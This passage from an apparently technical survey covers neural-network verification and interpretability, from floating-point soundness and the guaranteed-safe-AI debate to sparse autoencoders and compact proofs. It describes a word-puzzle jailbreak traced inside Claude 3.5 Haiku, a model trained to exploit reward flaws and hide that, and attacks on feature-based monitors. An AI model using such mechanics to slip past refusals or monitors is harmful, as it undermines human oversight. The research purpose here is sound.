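Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding inside the verifier can't produce a false proof about the exact function. Szász and colleagues point out that these bounds may still not contain what another computer will calculate. They prove that interval bounds do cover the deployed program if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of operations as that program. This requires fixing all three in advance, which may mean giving up some of the speed of parallel hardware. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit.

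A more direct approach is to verify the program's code with general-purpose software verifiers, which already model computer arithmetic exactly. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 short C programs with known correct answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered correctly on 11% of the programs and incorrectly on 3%, so about a fifth of their definite answers were wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at once, and supplying explicit code for mathematical functions helped little. The tools have improved over the years, but for now they are much less useful on networks than the specialised verifiers they might replace.

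Rounding also makes it harder to say what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both correct under the rules. In 2026, the organisers required an input to meet the original conditions exactly and used one fixed version of a standard program to calculate the output. A tool still got credit if the output missed the required value by at most 0.0001, but such a result could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a different program might classify some borderline cases differently.

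### Attacks outside the specification

Even a correct proof about the deployed program covers only the input changes in the threat model, and an attacker has no reason to choose the changes that are easiest to analyse. A network provably robust to synonym replacement might still fail when an attacker inserts invisible characters or rewrites the whole message. Both attacks worked against spam filters in the experiments described earlier.

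The changes a network is verified against can be far smaller than those it meets in use. The 2026 competition included networks that recognise indoor objects and had to remain correct when the camera moved slightly. Four tools proved robustness in 93 of 100 cases, but the permitted movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. A bump could easily move the camera a thousand times further. The specification also gave each pixel its own range, so it included combinations of pixel values that no camera movement would produce.

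Researchers can use a second neural network to define more realistic changes. For another benchmark in the competition, a network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks that a classifier labels all of them correctly. Several tools proved this in 64 of 72 cases. The proofs cover the images this generator can produce, which may not include every way a person might slant a digit. Text has a similar problem because regions of embedding space don't correspond exactly to the sentences people write.

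#### Inputs that nobody has verified

Local robustness concerns inputs close to particular examples, usually taken from a test set. One image classifier in the competition got 83.5% of its test images right, and alpha-beta-CROWN certified 66% of them against changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. This suggests that about two-thirds of similar new images would also be provably robust, but not which ones. An attacker can look for one of the others, just as a spammer can write many drafts and send the one that gets through.

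An owner could respond by running the verifier on each input as it arrives. Suppose an attacker changed $x_0$ into $x'$, moving it by at most $\epsilon$. Then $x_0$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $x'$. If the verifier proves that the network gives the same label to every input within $\epsilon$ of $x'$, then $x_0$ and $x'$ get the same label and the attack has failed. The owner can establish this without seeing $x_0$. But the guarantee holds only if the attacker stayed within $\epsilon$, and the network may have mislabelled $x_0$ in the first place. Verification can also take too long. For six image classifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 local problems within 1,000 seconds each.

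For some systems, tools can verify a property for every input at once. The competition's cersyve benchmark concerns networks that classify whether a controlled physical system is in a safe state. Its designers combined each network with the controller and the equations that describe how the system moves. The verifier must show that every state the network accepts as safe within a bounded region satisfies the safety constraints and never leads to a state the network would reject. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving the property in six and refuting it in six. But each state consists of only two to six numbers, and the designers could write equations for how it changes, whereas nobody has comparable equations for what an email means.

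#### Neighbourhoods with more than one correct label

Local robustness assumes that every input in the neighbourhood has the same correct label. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues investigated how often this assumption is false. They ran the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, and examined the counterexamples. In one, the verifier altered a 0 until the network classified it as a 6. The altered image does look like a 6, so the network's answer was reasonable.

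Since people could not examine thousands of images, the researchers used a panel of other networks to check them. They counted a counterexample as a false positive if at least about 30% of the panel gave it the same supposedly wrong label. By this test, 48 of 695 counterexamples (7%) were false positives for one digit classifier, compared with 2% for one photograph classifier. The researchers also checked these images by eye and found many false positives that the test had missed. Their corrections raised the figures to 79 of 695 (11%) for digits and 35 of 615 (6%) for photographs.

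Afzal and colleagues conclude that ordinary robustness checks can be too strict, because a verifier may fail to certify a network that an expert would trust. For security, the more serious error is certifying a network that an expert would reject. If a neighbourhood around a 0 contains an image that is clearly a 6, and the verifier proves that the network classifies every image in that neighbourhood as a 0, it has proved that the network misclassifies the 6. An attacker could use such an image to get a 6 read as a 0. The study looked only at counterexamples, so it doesn't show how many successful proofs have this flaw.

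As a remedy, the researchers let the network give any label that the panel rates as plausible for the original image. The false positive rate for the digit classifier then fell to 3%, and the number of verified images rose from 294 to 307. But the guarantee now depends on the outputs of several other networks, and Papernot and colleagues showed experimentally that networks can share weaknesses. A formal specification can only approximate the correct label when that label is a matter of human judgement.

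### Can anyone specify harm?

Researchers disagree about whether the same problem rules out proofs of safety for more powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining three components. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model. The cersyve benchmark has the same structure on a smaller scale, with the equations of motion as the world model.

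In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, objects that somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate enough, and would rather put the effort into identifying threats directly. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that treating computer arithmetic as exact makes conclusions about networks irrelevant, and that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. The first of these objections is too strong for honestly trained networks with large proved margins, but the second still holds. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, and the tools verified narrow properties of it.

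Andrew Dickson made a longer case in 2024. One of his examples is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal methods to rule out certain internal faults in the code, but this did not prove that the rover would land safely, which also depended on hardware, weather and terrain. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis in which software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. He also asks how a user could confirm that a proof describes the machine in front of them. The backdoored networks of Szász and colleagues illustrate this concern, since networks with the same weights behaved very differently on different computers.

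Dickson's central example is a machine that synthesises DNA. Proving that it can't produce anything harmful would require a model of how any possible sequence affects the human body, which biologists are nowhere near having. Defenders of formal verification replied that some of the proposals are narrower, such as proving that a machine can't produce particular known pathogens. That proof is possible, but it would cover only the listed pathogens, just as a text filter that blocks a fixed list of words covers only those words. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also discusses keeping the risk of harmful uses below a set limit, and Dickson's objection applies to that broader aim.

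Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe systems in a paper with Max Tegmark, accepted most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He argued that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. They could prove, for example, that no attacker of a specified class can extract a cryptographic key from a device. An untrusted AI system could still propose designs or actions if it had to supply a proof with each one. A small, trusted gatekeeper would check each proof and block any proposal whose proof failed. The gatekeeper wouldn't need to analyze the AI system's weights, so nobody would have to verify a huge network.

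Omohundro also expected AI to make such proofs much easier to produce, and cited forecasts that by 2026 AI systems would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates. AI systems now produce research-level proofs, and Vibecheck's second place in the competition shows that they can also help build good verifiers. This weakens one of Dickson's arguments, that AI would provide major help only once it was superhuman, by which time the help would come too late. It weakens his main argument less, because a better prover doesn't establish which property to prove or whether the world model is right.

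Another participant in the exchange explained why some properties are much harder to state than others. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, since this concerns only the program's own behaviour. Proving that the program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database would require a description of every system it might contact. Similarly, a gatekeeper can enforce a rule about which commands leave a system, but the rule prevents harm only if whoever wrote it anticipated how those commands could cause harm. Omohundro also conceded that an AI system acting outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem.

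Omohundro and his critics agree that a proof applies to a formal model and protects the real system only as far as the model is accurate. Both sides consider verification valuable for software, and Hatfield-Dodds wants it to remain part of a wider set of safety methods. They disagree about how much serious harm has to pass through points that engineers can describe precisely, such as a login, a chip or a list of forbidden sequences. Omohundro thinks that physics and engineering provide good enough models to secure most of these points. His critics reply that engineers' models are approximations for particular purposes and often depend on measurements rather than derivations from basic laws.

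Omohundro's approach is hard to apply to language. A gatekeeper could provably enforce a precise rule, such as stopping a chatbot from sending any message that contains a listed password. Misinformation, which is Dickson's example, can't be defined that precisely, because a true statement can mislead when repeated in another context. To prove that a message will mislead nobody, a verifier would need a model of everyone who might read it.

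## What interpretability reveals about attacks, and how stable its findings are

Interpretability research doesn't need a specification, so it might help with properties that nobody has managed to state. Suppose a film-review classifier provably resists every permitted synonym swap. Looking inside it might show what makes it call a review positive, such as words of praise or the studio's name. If it relied on the studio's name, researchers would have found a weakness that no list of synonyms covers. If it handled all reviews by the same sensible process, its owner would have some reason to expect good results on reviews unlike those in the test set.

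These benefits depend on faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the computation the network performs.

### Ways of explaining a decision

Input attribution gives each part of an input a score for its effect on the output. The simplest score is the gradient, which can be misleading when an effect has reached its limit. Take a network that computes

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

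The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, which suggests that $x$ doesn't matter, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

A popular alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, which represents the absence of information, to the real input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give a formula that amounts to this score for input $i$:

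$$(x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. The score is therefore $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the full change in the output.

Attribution can show that a word mattered, but not what the network did with it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computation itself. Individual neurons are poor units to study because a typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. On this account, each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons, and the directions overlap. Llama 3 8B, for example, uses 4,096 numbers to score more than 128,000 possible next tokens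 (words or fragments of words).

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to separate the overlapping concepts. If $h$ is the list of numbers that a model holds for one token at some layer, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}} \approx h .$$

Each number in $z$ is a feature, which researchers take to stand for a recognisable concept. The function $\phi$ may be a ReLU or TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest values. Training pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct $h$ accurately while keeping most features at zero. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines an autoencoder for GPT-2 that turns 768 numbers into 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active at a time. Another language model can label each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

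A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point but not how the model reached it. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. A transcoder has the same formula as a sparse autoencoder, but its training target is the output of an MLP:

$$W_{\text{dec}}\, \phi(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \text{MLP}(h).$$

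Researchers can use a transcoder's weights to follow how earlier features contribute to later ones. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

Circuit tracing connects features to explain a whole response. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, with a transcoder with 30 million features. For each prompt, they copied the original model's attention patterns and added error terms to make up any remaining difference. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token, and removed the weak links. The remaining graph is a hypothesis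 about the circuit, the part of the model that carries out the behaviour.

When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. To check this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". Such an intervention is better evidence than a plausible graph because it changes the original model, not the replacement model used to build the graph. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

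### Predictive patterns that people don't notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that when an imperceptible change to a photograph fools a network, the network may be responding to a real pattern that predicts the label. Training rewards a network for using any such pattern, including those too faint for people to notice.

For a task with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, they consider any quantity $f(x)$ that a program could compute from an image, scaled to average zero. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

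$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\ y f(x + \delta)\right] > 0 .$$

A pattern that meets only the left-hand condition helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it. The researchers call such patterns "non-robust features", where "features" means properties of the data, not quantities inside a network.

To test the idea, they trained a new network only on images whose labels almost all look wrong to a person. For example, they would slightly alter a picture of a dog until an existing network classified it as a cat, then add it to the training set with the label "cat". They tested the new network on ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original images.

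In a stricter version, all images in a category received the same wrong label, so every dog was labeled a cat, for example. A network that learned from what people see in those images would label ordinary dogs as cats. The new network still classified 43.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned largely from the faint alterations, so they contain information that also holds for real images.

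This may also explain why attacks transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the altered images. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the kinds that learned the most from those images.

The experiments manipulated training images, so they don't show how a network represents these patterns. The patterns also don't account for every attack. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit them. It's unclear how much of this applies to text, where an attacker can't make such tiny changes.

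Ilyas and colleagues point out that if networks rely on patterns people can't perceive, no explanation of those networks can be both faithful and meaningful to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues more optimistically that fragile patterns can be entangled with robust, recognisable ones, and so may be easier to interpret than adversarial alterations make them look.

### Interference between features

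Superposition offers an explanation based on the network's internals. If each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 and an activation $a_i$, then reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, (v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from other features. It usually stays small because few features are active at once on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can look for inputs that activate many. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.2 changes the reading for feature $j$ by 0.02, while raising all 50 by that amount changes it by 1.

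*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks' vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this work with networks that represent 100 features in 20 hidden units. They varied how often each feature appeared in the data, since rarer features lead to more superposition, and found that vulnerability generally rose with superposition. When they instead used adversarial training to make the networks more robust, superposition fell.

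But the amount of superposition didn't fully determine robustness. Vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

Evidence from a realistic network is weaker. Gorton and Lewis could not control or directly measure superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the network with different levels of robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better, as expected if those versions have less superposition. The researchers couldn't think of another explanation, but a network that ignores fragile patterns might be easier to reconstruct for other reasons.

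Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out what the best attack should look like. Their artificial network compresses an input into $h = W_e x$ and gives class $k$ the score $w_k \cdot h$. To raise the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$, the most effective change of a given length is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

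Attacks that followed the gradient came close to this prediction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, their similarity to the prediction was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

This agreement is not strong evidence about superposition. Arora et al. (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, caution that an attack formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of vulnerability. The formula above gives the best attack on any linear network of this form, whether or not its features overlap. A more informative experiment gave the network as many dimensions as classes, so its features no longer overlapped. None of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

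The researchers also found that 98% of attacks transferred between networks whose training data led them to arrange their features in nearly the same way. With unstructured data, networks arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred.

They then tested transformer-based image classifiers with a narrow layer inserted before the final scores. When this layer used two numbers to represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation was only 0.16. The narrow layer also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 58.7%, so the explanation worked best in networks too inaccurate for most uses.

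Less artificial networks may have the same problem to some extent. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary. They mainly studied the final layer, where the directions for each class are known. Studying earlier layers would first require finding the features with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

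### Tracing a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Lindsey and colleagues traced how one partly worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt hid the subject of a harmful request in a word puzzle. The model solved the puzzle, began to comply, and refused only after its first sentence.

When the researchers made the request openly, features for the dangerous subject and features for a request to make it together activated features for harmful requests, and the model refused. With the puzzle, the model assembled the answer piece by piece without first combining the pieces internally into the dangerous concept. Even after writing the word, it didn't connect it with the request for instructions until it had restated the request in its own answer. By then it was partway through a sentence, which it tended to finish.

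The researchers tested this account by artificially activating a feature for the specific request as soon as the word appeared. This activated features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse immediately. Activating more general features for the dangerous subject raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%.

The tracing identified a missing connection that a developer could try to repair and that might matter for other disguised requests, whereas an attack experiment would have shown only that the prompt worked. But the same analysis also suggested a change to the prompt that made the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

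The method missed part of the mechanism. Its graphs include only active features, so they couldn't directly show why the refusal features stayed inactive. They also don't explain how attention patterns arise. When the researchers suppressed features that mark the start of a sentence, the model refused directly if they held attention fixed, but kept complying if attention could change. Changes in attention therefore affected whether the model refused, and the graphs don't explain those changes.

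This example also involved one prompt and one model, and the researchers chose to present cases where their method had worked. They say that if they looked for a problem using present methods and found none, this would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because they might easily have missed it.

Some of their findings extended beyond a single prompt. They examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to keep this secret. One feature related to those flaws was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the dialogue format. Suppressing such features reduced the probability of one resulting habit, adding an unrequested verse after a poem, from about 48% to 12%. This is closer to finding a weakness that nobody specified, although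 they knew about the hidden goal before they looked.

### Early tests of explanations

Researchers have known for years that attribution can be unstable. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that imperceptible changes to an image can drastically change its attribution scores while leaving the predicted label the same. Their attack worked on several methods, including integrated gradients.

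An explanation can also be too stable. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and checked whether the attribution maps changed. The maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, so they couldn't have been explaining what the network had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. Plain gradients passed the test. Integrated gradients gave an intermediate result, with the signs of the scores changing but the object's outline still visible, so a person might not have noticed anything wrong.

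*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results depend on the images. With images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too.

Sparse autoencoders have similar problems. Ladner and Althoff cite work by Heap and colleagues, who found that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), some features also depend on the random numbers used to start an autoencoder's training. Features that reappeared across training runs were easier to interpret. Their descriptions were about 4.5 times as likely as those of unstable features to identify perfectly where the feature was active. The unstable features often concerned spelling or punctuation.

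Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked the explanations by searching for the single-token replacement or addition that would most disrupt the features. In one example, replacing one token doubled the overlap between the features of two unrelated texts. Across several Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, they could manipulate the features in most of the scenarios they tried without much effect on the model's internal activity.

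*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes one way this can happen. Under the TopK rule, a small change in scores can push a feature below the cutoff, which turns it off completely. Monitors that read a model's internal activity to detect harmful requests can also be vulnerable to attack.

### How far rewording can shift an explanation

Ladner and Althoff tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders from five families of small open-weight models, with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters. In each test sentence, they picked a target word with several meanings and reworded the text before it. The mildest rewording replaced one word with a synonym. A stronger one replaced every content word before the target, and the strongest used a language model to rephrase the sentence.

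For each sentence, they recorded the model's activity at the target word under all the rewordings and took the smallest box that contained the results. They then searched the box for the point that most changed the 20 strongest features. If $A$ is the original set of 20 features and $B$ is the new set, the overlap is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} .$$

An overlap of 1 means the sets are identical. If the sets share 10 of their 20 features, they contain 30 different features between them, and the overlap is $10/30$, or 0.33. The table gives the overlap in the worst layer of each model.

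| Model | Explanation method | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | sparse autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | sparse autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | sparse autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
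| Llama 3.2 1B | sparse autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

GPT-2's sparse autoencoder did worst. An overlap of 0.27 means that eight or nine of the 20 features remained, and 0.05 means that about two did. A full rephrasing brought every overlap below 0.4.

These numbers describe the worst points the search found in each box, not actual pairs of sentences, so real rewordings may change the features less. In the paper's main illustration, the sentence asks how someone could culture a laboratory sample, and the rewording changes "someone" to "somebody". Four biology-related features dropped out of the top eight, which might mislead a safety auditor who relied on them. But the search of the box produced this effect, and the researchers don't show that the word swap alone would.

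### Certified bounds on an explanation's error

Stability alone is a poor goal. A sparse autoencoder whose features were the same for every input would always have an overlap of 1 and would explain nothing. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured faithfulness throughout each box $H$. They looked for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\|h - \text{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \leq \delta \ \text{ for every } h \in H,$$

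where $\text{SAE}(h)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. This means that no number in the reconstruction is wrong by more than $\delta$. For a transcoder, they compared its output with that of the MLP it imitates.

As with robustness, an attack and a verifier give bounds on opposite sides, and here the attack gives the lower bound and the verifier the upper. Verifying one sentence at one layer typically took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

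*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) takes a statistical approach instead. It uses sparse autoencoders to build a stand-in for a language model, and draws on methods for bounding how well a model's performance carries over to new data. Such bounds usually concern average performance on data from the same source, so they wouldn't cover text an attacker chose.

Ladner and Althoff certified that the sparse autoencoder's error was typically below 1 in an early layer of GPT-2. The error grew in later layers, enough that they doubt the explanations mean much. Loose verifier bounds can't account for the whole increase, because the errors found by attacks also grew.

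They then retrained the sparse autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 with a method similar to certified training, which penalises the size of the set of possible errors. The certified bound on the error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, which made the explanations shorter.

The error could still be large. After retraining, the median certified bound was about 50, while the boxes typically extended only about 0.7 from their centres, so the guarantee allowed errors far larger than the differences between the rewordings. In a separate test with boxes that extended only 0.01, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30. The researchers suggest that retraining made the autoencoder more robust but somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, and that this trade-off helps only in larger boxes.

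The verifier also calculates the lowest and highest strength of each feature within a box. A feature is certain to stay among the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest strength. For the layer-6 autoencoder, only two or three of the original 20 features met this condition, even with retraining. The others might stay in the top 20 under every rewording, but the verifier could not prove it.

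#### Changed explanations may be accurate

When rewording a sentence changes the active features, the explanation may have failed, or the model may be processing the sentence differently, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this ambiguity and attribute the small number of provably retained features partly to the model's own fragility. The model's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the mildest rewordings.

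The 21% figure doesn't show how much of the instability comes from changes in the model's computation. A prediction can change with little difference in the computation if two words were almost equally likely, and it can stay the same even when the computation changes considerably. Comparing the overlap for rewordings that did and didn't change the prediction would help to separate these cases. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the autoencoders cause at least some of the instability, since the attacks changed the features while the model's activity stayed nearly the same.

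#### Each layer has its own guarantee

Ladner and Althoff verified each layer separately. They built each box from activity they had recorded for particular rewordings, and did not prove that every permitted rewording would produce activity inside it. Together, the certificates therefore don't provide a guarantee covering every step from the text to the explanation.

The researchers propose linking the layers by proving that every possible output of one block fits inside the box for the next. The boxes are still too small for this. At layer 6 of GPT-2, they would have to be about five times larger, and larger boxes make the bounds looser. Retraining the language model itself might help, since a more robust model would pass a narrower range of activity to the next layer.

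Even with a complete chain of such proofs, an auditor who read only the active features would see no sign of a dangerous concept if the sparse autoencoder had no feature for it. Ladner and Althoff suggest that features may be missing if the certified error stays large despite retraining, in which case developers could add more.

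## Proofs built from an understanding of the network

Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to check an explanation, but explanations can also help with verification, because somebody who understands how a network works may need much less computation to prove something about it. For example, proving the first small network in the section on proof methods robust with interval bounds required splitting the input range in two, but anyone who notices that at most one of its two ReLUs is on at a time can skip the splitting.

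### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had one attention layer and no MLPs. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

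The aim was to prove a lower bound $b$ on this accuracy:

$$\Pr_t\left[M(t) = \max(t)\right] \geq b,$$

where $t$ is a random sequence and $M(t)$ is the network's answer. Each proof has two parts. A program calculates $b$ from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They wrote 102 such programs and ran them on all 151 networks.

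They also worked out how the networks find the answer. The attention layer gives each of the four numbers a share of attention and raises that number's output score in proportion. The share grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. In the sequence 20, 50, 47, 3, the 50 gets about 41 times the share of the 47, or almost 98% of the total, so the network outputs 50. The margin is smaller in a sequence such as 49, 50, 49, 49, where the 50 gets only about 53%. The order of the numbers also affects the scores slightly, as does a direct path from the last number to the output that bypasses the attention layer.

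The brute-force program uses none of this and runs the network on every sequence. It takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion, and its bound is the exact accuracy, 99.92%. Adding one more number to the sequence would multiply the number of cases by 64.

A second program, called cubic, uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. A mixture of distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. For 20, 50, 47, 3, the program can therefore check simpler sequences that keep the 50 as the largest number and the 3 at the end, such as 20, 50, 20, 3 and 47, 50, 47, 3. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. The program only has to check combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one other), of which there are at most $64^3$, or about 262,000. It takes $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer than brute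 force, and proves an accuracy of 95.31%.

To shorten the proof further, the researchers had to avoid going through combinations of three. Their sub-cubic programs group all numbers well below the largest and assume that each does as much harm as the worst in the group, which is reasonable because small numbers get little attention. The programs treat the direct path similarly. One takes about $2^{21}$ operations, a sixteenth as many as the cubic program, but proves an accuracy of only 70.2%.

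Even that figure depends on adding up worst cases carefully. Suppose a margin is the sum of two terms, $y$ and $1 - y + z$, where $y$ is 0 or 1 and $z$ is −0.1 or 0.1. The true minimum is 0.9. Taking the minimum of each term separately gives $0 - 0.1 = -0.1$, because the first term is lowest when $y$ is 0 and the second when $y$ is 1. Someone who knows that $z$ matters little can average the second term over $z$, which gives $1 - y$, and move that average into the first term. The first term is then always 1, the second is $z$, and the bound is 0.9. Without this adjustment, a sub-cubic proof of about the same length guaranteed an accuracy of 34.9%.

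### Unexplained noise

The shorter proofs give weaker bounds because no explanation covers everything in a network. Researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which means replacing the parts it leaves out with zeros or typical values and checking whether the behaviour survives. In these networks, zeroing the effect of word order on attention barely changed average accuracy. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation that uses the most harmful values possible.

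Their attention scores illustrate the difference. For each network, the scores form a table with 64 rows and 64 columns, one entry for each pairing of a last number with a number that might receive attention. A single pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the number receiving attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so what remains is tiny. The table is a product of several matrices, and multiplying them out takes many operations. A shorter proof would simplify each matrix first and bound the error in each. But it would have to allow for those errors reinforcing each other when multiplied, and that worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the resulting bound on accuracy useless.

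The worst-case total of many small errors can be much larger than the typical total. A hundred errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.1 if their signs are random. To use the smaller figure, a proof has to establish that the errors mostly cancel. That requires either more calculation or a reason why they must cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason that people could understand.

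A better bound on the noise can make a proof much stronger. When the researchers simplified the direct path and used a standard bound for the remainder, they could prove an accuracy of 0.0003%. A bound designed for the purpose raised this to 63.3% with about the same number of operations.

The strength of a proof can therefore test how faithful an explanation is to the network. Proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds for networks whose attention scores were closer to the simple pattern. These bounds test an explanation of the whole network, not just of one layer as certified bounds on a sparse autoencoder's error do. But the researchers say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They also could not significantly shorten the part about how the network copies numbers, which they understood less well.

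The theorem's main limitation for security is that it concerns average accuracy. It covers every possible input, unlike a proof of local robustness, but it permits failures. A bound of 95.31% means the network might be wrong on up to 787,000 sequences. An average network is actually wrong on about 13,000, and an attacker needs to find only one of them. The cubic program identifies the sequences on which it proves the network correct, so an owner could in principle reject all the others. With the sub-cubic program, this would mean rejecting about 30% of inputs.

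The average is also over sequences drawn uniformly at random, which suits a number puzzle but not language, since nearly all random strings of words are nonsense. The method extends to other distributions, but nobody can write down the distribution of messages that attackers will send.

### Circuits that provably match the network

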